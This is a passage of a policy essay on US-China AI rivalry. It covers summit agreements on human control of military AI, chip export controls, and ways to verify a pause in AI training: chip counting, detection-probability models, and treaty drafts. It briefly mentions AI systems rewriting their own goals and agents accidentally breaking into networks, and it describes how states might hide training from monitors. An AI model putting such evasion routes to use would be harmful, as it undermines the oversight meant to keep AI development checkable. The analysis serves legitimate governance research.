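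Americans have made the same criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the rules. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to go public after two consecutive profitable quarters. American technology companies had also used China for their own ends before. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. After eight years of hearing executives cite China to argue against regulation, Chinese readers had reason to be suspicious when those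 executives began to talk about safety.

Some of the evidence fits the commercial explanation poorly. A company that wanted only to freeze its lead would be unlikely to invite outsiders to inspect its training methods and report its failures. The explanation also doesn't account for the hundreds of Google and Meta employees who signed the July letter even though their companies were behind. Amodei may well be sincere and also stand to gain. But Beijing can't judge his sincerity from his essay, because a calculating leader would publish much the same one. Chinese developers would need to see an offer that a calculating leader would not make, such as a slowdown longer than the American lead or some relief from the chip controls, and Amodei has ruled out both.

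Beijing's official response was milder in tone. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and ruthless competition would hinder global AI governance, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, which cites Bloomberg. China's standards body, working with the internet regulator, has said that AI may go beyond human control and needs monitoring. But officials treat security at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and have shown no willingness to accept outside limits on development.

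Kanchwala describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December where senior Chinese experts set out their own position. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, said evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He said aviation still innovates under strict safety rules. Gao Wen, the director of a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

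Gao's exception is wider than it sounds, because an AI that builds its own successor could easily give it different goals. A rule against that would cover some of what Amodei wants to regulate with his speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Such a rule also resembles the red line that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session, pointed out that a developer may not know beforehand when a model will cross any such limit.

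### Will any lead be large enough?

Qian doubts that Washington will ever consider the American lead large enough for a slowdown. People there told her that stricter chip controls would widen the lead and make the United States more comfortable with pacing. She infers from the range of American policies aimed at slowing China that a larger lead will always seem better. Chinese models have tested months behind American ones throughout the past year, while commentators have said that China was catching up.

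Qian thinks this happens because people count other Chinese strengths as if they were progress at the frontier. When a benchmark shows a comfortable lead, they turn to talent, electricity or data. She examines several of these and finds most of them weak:

- *Talent.* Some well-known researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much.
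- *Electricity.* China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use without advanced chips.
- *Data.* Both sides train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. The later stages of training increasingly rely on specialised data, and there the Chinese suppliers are less developed.

The same thing happens with the uses of AI. Someone who accepts that American models are better can still argue that China is ahead in spreading AI through its economy, or that more people around the world use its open models. Even a large lead at the frontier wouldn't settle that worry, because it is about how widely each country's AI is used. Qian warns that "get ahead first" can then serve as an argument against ever regulating the speed of AI.

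One way to lengthen the American lead is to develop AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, which advocates of pacing want to slow. A government that races to get far enough ahead to slow down may reach the dangerous stage of development before its lead is large enough.

Qian is less convincing when she calls the problem more psychological than a matter of capability. When measurements of the lead are poor, it is reasonable to want a margin, and a cautious official would plan on the shortest estimate rather than the average. Even an accurate figure is less reassuring if recursive self-improvement can turn a small advantage into a large one within weeks. But an official with these concerns could still name a number and say what evidence would change it.

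### Nationality inside the companies

OpenAI blocked access to its models from within China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and refused to serve any company more than half owned by firms from China or other countries on its excluded list, wherever that company operated. The ban applies Anthropic's view that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Anthropic explained that the law in the excluded countries can compel a firm to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. Standard Oil had this problem with IG Farben, which could keep its promises only as far as the German government allowed. Because Anthropic's ban is based on ownership, a Chinese-owned firm can't regain access by behaving well.

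The dispute over copying by distillation has done more direct harm. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to NDTV Profit. Outsiders can't check these figures. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it also competes with the firms it accuses. OpenAI and American officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of similar conduct.

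MiniMax had joined the Seoul commitments. Distillation doesn't breach them, but an American developer that believes the accusation is unlikely to trust MiniMax to keep a promise that is harder to check. The natural defence against copying also makes restraint harder to verify. A company that fears distillation reveals less of how its models reason and lets fewer people use them, which leaves its rivals with less evidence of how far it has advanced.

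National loyalty can't divide the American and Chinese AI industries as neatly as it divided the academies in 1914, because the American industry employs so many Chinese researchers. They made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to a count Qian cites. Some have found it hard to accept their employer's view of China. Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that his disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40% of his decision.

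In China the pressure comes from the state. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. Such private advice can stop people from travelling, much as refusing them passports did in 1917, and it leaves even less of a record.

The dispute between the two countries has also drawn in scientific bodies. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes a large share of the world's computing research, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the American government put the company on a trade blacklist. Chinese scientists protested, and the institute lifted the ban within a week, once the American government had clarified that it was unnecessary. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS,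 one of the largest AI conferences, announced restrictions on institutions under American sanctions. They backed down within days, after Chinese scientific associations threatened to withdraw their support. Both organisations were trying to obey American law and at first read it more strictly than they needed to.

Researchers from the two countries still meet. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies should dominate a technology this powerful. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really Amodei's only reason.

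## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what could be checked

American developers have left negotiations with China to their government, so a shared limit on AI now depends on what Washington and Beijing agree. By early December 2026 the two governments had affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and started a dialogue. Washington also reports an understanding on military AI. None of this limits what a developer in either country may train or release.

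### From Lima to Washington

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither can check whether the other complies. The declaration also required little of them, since neither military had shown any wish to let computers make that decision.

David Lawder of Reuters reported from the May 2026 summit in Beijing that Trump administration officials and their Chinese counterparts were discussing guardrails for AI and planned a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Days later China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Misuse by terrorists and gangs is an easy subject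 to start with because neither government has to give up anything it wants for itself.

Xi visited Washington in late September. According to China's account of the talks, summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. The White House fact sheet announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, which is to meet next by November. Beijing also confirmed the channel and the November session.

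The AI channel needs clear rules to work, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Washington and Moscow were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI channel could be just as useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese networks, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. This would work only if Washington was willing to admit the accident and Beijing believed the explanation.

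Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, which is two to four times the half-year that most measurements suggest. If he were right, the United States would already have time for the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants, but Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going.

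### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in prepared remarks that the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The plan includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

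Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first limit would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not, because few generals would call one strike a major action.

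The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That passage doesn't mention military operations, and it describes what Xi wants rather than an agreement with Trump.

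BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent's description nor Xinhua's supports this. Reuters, which carried Bessent's interview, mentions "other safeguards" on military use, so "minimum guardrails" may be a loose label for the same understanding. There is no good evidence of a separate agreement on civilian AI.

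| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (2024) | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | No |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A mechanism for AI incidents | It would see the warnings sent, but not those held back |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | Next session by November | A session in November | Yes, by attending |
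| Military AI (November 2026) | Humans involved in military decisions, or at least major ones | AI should always remain under human control | No |

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard even with goodwill, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation before approving it.

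On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that his government opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. He also said the technology had some downsides that required care. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), contrasts the two leaders. Their speeches support that contrast, but Xi hasn't proposed a limit on development either.

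### Chip controls and the road to Miami

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still train models by renting computing power in data centres abroad. The new rules restrict that too. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. He added that Chinese customers were ordering few of them while trying to build their own industry. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules.

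Export controls are imposed by one side on the other, so they aren't joint restraint, but they would affect any later agreement. Washington could offer to ease them, as it offered the promise about Guam and the Philippines in 1922. The controls may also make a limit harder to verify, by leading China to rely more on its own chips. The United States can estimate how many American chips China holds partly from sales records, but it will have no such records for chips that China designs and makes itself.

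Beijing has also been adding controls. On 30 November it announced that exports of certain walking robots and their parts would need a licence from 29 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an investors' briefing that draws on Reuters and the *South China Morning Post*. The briefing also reports that curbs on selected AI products may follow, and it lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan as topics for the next Trump–Xi meeting.

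That meeting is due at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that Washington has narrowed the summit's agenda to what it considers economic priorities. The two presidents will also be short of time, because their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

### How much detection is enough

If the two governments did agree to limit AI training, each would have to decide whether to cheat. Suppose a secret violation brings a state a gain of G if nobody notices, and costs it L if the other side catches it, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings on average

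(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative, meaning a state can expect to lose by cheating, when p is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 2 and L = 3, the other side needs a better than 40% chance of catching a violation. If G rises to 6, it needs a better than 67% chance. Inspections that were once adequate can therefore become inadequate just because a breakthrough in AI has become more valuable.

The condition assumes that a state caught cheating is always punished, but the Soviet Union faced little punishment for its biological weapons programme. If a state expects its rival to act on only half the violations it detects, the required chance of detection doubles. It rises to 80% at G = 2 and to 133% at G = 6, where even perfect inspection would not deter cheating.

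Monitors are also less likely to detect a secret training project if it is shorter, and using more chips shortens it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing the project each month, they have a 46% chance over a year but only 26% over six months. With G = 2 and L = 3, they would deter the year-long project but not the six-month one.

### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

*Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, combines most of the checks researchers have proposed. In it, the United States and China declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters, and they open their research to the other country.

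Counting new chips is the most practical check, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to count, since smugglers have brought some into China through companies that hide the real buyer. A chip's response time can show roughly where it is. If it answers a server within a hundredth of a second, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back and can't go faster than light. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, but a treaty would have to make something like it compulsory, including on Chinese chips.

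Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can detect the building, the power lines and the heat. But a government could spread the same chips over twenty sites of seven megawatts each. These would look much like ordinary factories, though the work would go more slowly. Satellite images also don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

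Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how chips are used. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a record of its data and code. An inspector picks a short stretch of the training at random and has it run again. If the result doesn't match the stored fingerprint, the record is false. The inspector needn't take the model away, but both sides must trust the computer that repeats the work. The method can catch a false record of a declared run, but an undeclared chip has no record to check, so the method depends on the count of chips.

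Another proposal is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer needs only a few. Slow links would therefore let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. This distinction is weakening because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce answers and then grading them, which is much like serving customers.

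Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Inspectors could start counting chips and visiting data centres fairly soon. Proving what thousands of chips are doing, without revealing the secrets that worry Coe and Vaynman, would take years of development. None of these devices can detect a new idea, such as a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. The other side would have to learn of it from interviews, informers or spies.

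### Why a pause gets harder to verify

During a pause, a state keeps the chips it may not use for training and continues to acquire more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a, and it closes a share δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader (δ here has nothing to do with patience). If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

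ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months, as long as a stays constant. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn, so it slows down. If it gets 80% of its initial progress from the leader, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months after the leader stops. A stationary leader would therefore have twice as long as its lead suggests.

While both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same. But in Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months and the speed of research doubles every year, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up sooner. It takes 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time monitors have to find a violation while the leader can still respond.

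Gan then gives each country invented payoffs. A joint pause is worth 2.5, racing alone and undetected 3.2, and a race between both 1.0. A cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it and resumes racing. The condition above gives 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter. Monitoring costs money, however, and each country will pay for it only while the pause is still worth more than a race:

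| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

With racing valued at 1.0, the agreement lasts until shortly before month 19. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the two sides never sign. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme, the agreement ends at month 11. If the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and this is also checked, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The five-year pause in *Plan A* would be longer than any of these agreements.

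A 32% chance of detection can deter a state from cheating, but a state that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that to one in ten at the start of the pause, monitors would need six times as many discoveries per month, which is more than three times as many as either country would pay for.

The response time shrinks in this model only because the follower's computing power keeps growing. A treaty that froze the number of chips as well as the training of models would keep the response time from shrinking. It would also stop companies from adding chips to serve their customers, a loss Gan doesn't include.

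He also estimates that the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and that a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research would cut it to 27%. If the leader paused alone for 12 months, the risk would fall nearly as much, to 29%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and 24 months would bring the risk down to 7%.

These figures assume that the first country to build an AI better than human experts in every field somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, and both programmes run to completion, the risk is 99% with a race and 79% with the 24-month joint pause, so the pause still helps, but much less. The percentages aren't forecasts, since they rest on the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's model of three laboratories.

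The game's payoffs are based on milder risks than the scenario's. Under the scenario's risks, a race would probably kill everyone, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat than respond by racing. The follower then has no reason to believe the leader's threat to race, and no amount of monitoring will deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then holds only until about month 10.

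The weakest part of the argument is its definition of winning. Gan assumes that a follower gains its prize by overtaking a leader that has paused. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level first. If the prize goes only to whoever reaches the final level first, this follower has no reason to cheat.

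In the model, a one-sided rule can raise the global risk. If the leader alone slows down whenever the monthly risk from its own models would exceed a ceiling, its own risk falls, but the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. This is because the ceiling slows the leader at the most advanced and dangerous stage, when the follower can catch up. Spending less on capability research and more on safety throughout lowers the global risk to 41%. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement might work like the ceiling if China doesn't adopt one too.

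Chip controls have two opposite effects on an agreement. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping China short of chips therefore leaves more time to respond. But a follower that expects to lose a race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves its place. If the leader would win 55% of the control over AI in a race instead of half, the agreement ends at month 11.

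### Proposals for a treaty

The most complete draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. They would also register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

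The two thresholds reinforce each other. At typical efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit, while 10,000 would need three days. A cheat with a small hidden cluster would therefore have to wait years unless it found a better method, so MIRI would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be the hardest part to enforce, and it would require governments to police what scientists write and code. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. The agreement would be very deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, so by their argument it would need strong penalties.

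MIRI would keep the limits until development can proceed safely, whereas *Plan A* sets dates, with a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040. A safety condition protects against restarting too early, but somebody has to judge when it has been met. If each government may decide for itself, the limit is as weak as the socialists' pledge of 1914. If both must agree, the one that gains from the pause can prolong it forever, so the other may refuse to sign the agreement at all. A fixed date avoids this dispute, though nobody can know how long the safety research will take. It also makes cheating less useful near the end, because a secret programme can't overtake the leader before the restart if the follower needs longer than that to catch up.

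In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed replacing the AI race with a multinational consortium that would develop the most advanced AI while a moratorium barred everyone else from doing so. Neither country would then have to fear the other's laboratory. The nearest precedent is the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. It failed because the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first.

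A joint laboratory would also teach both countries the same methods, so either could leave with them. Gan finds that two equal countries can't sustain a pause at all if a six-month lead is enough to win, and can sustain one for only about a year if winning takes a twelve-month lead. The laboratory would therefore need even closer monitoring of everything outside it than a pause between unequal rivals would.

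The leader could instead try to convince the follower that it would not exploit its lead, for example by committing itself to share the benefits. In Gan's example, a surviving country values the future at 5 if it controls AI and at 1 if its rival does. If an American promise raised the second figure to 1.5 for China, his formulas imply that the agreement could last until China needed only 4.7 months to catch up, instead of 6.9. But a promise that raised it to 2 would undermine the agreement, because China would then rather accept American control than resume a dangerous race. It would no longer respond to American cheating, so nothing would stop Washington from cheating.

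The larger difficulty is that China would have to believe the promise. A country far enough ahead to dominate others is also strong enough to break its promises, so only concessions it makes before gaining that lead do much to reassure others. Trump has said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute recommends talking to China without signing anything, which is roughly what the two governments are doing. The argument is that talks require little of either side and can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, made a similar argument about trade. He suggests in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that both sides may prefer to begin with something easy, because results there can build trust for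 harder subjects.

The talks are at risk because they depend on the people holding them. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost the midterm elections. A new leader can also withdraw from a treaty, but usually has to give notice. Either side can end a dialogue by no longer answering invitations, and the other has no rule to appeal to.

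Talks could still prepare for a limit that neither government wants yet. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to find out whether their instruments could check a limit on underground tests. The two governments had signed that limit in 1974 but had not ratified it, partly because the United States doubted it could verify Soviet compliance. They ratified it in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial with AI by declaring a small training run and letting the other side check it on equipment both had inspected. The trial would reveal no frontier secrets and commit neither country to a limit. However, the plans Bessent described for the dialogue cover testing models, not verifying training.
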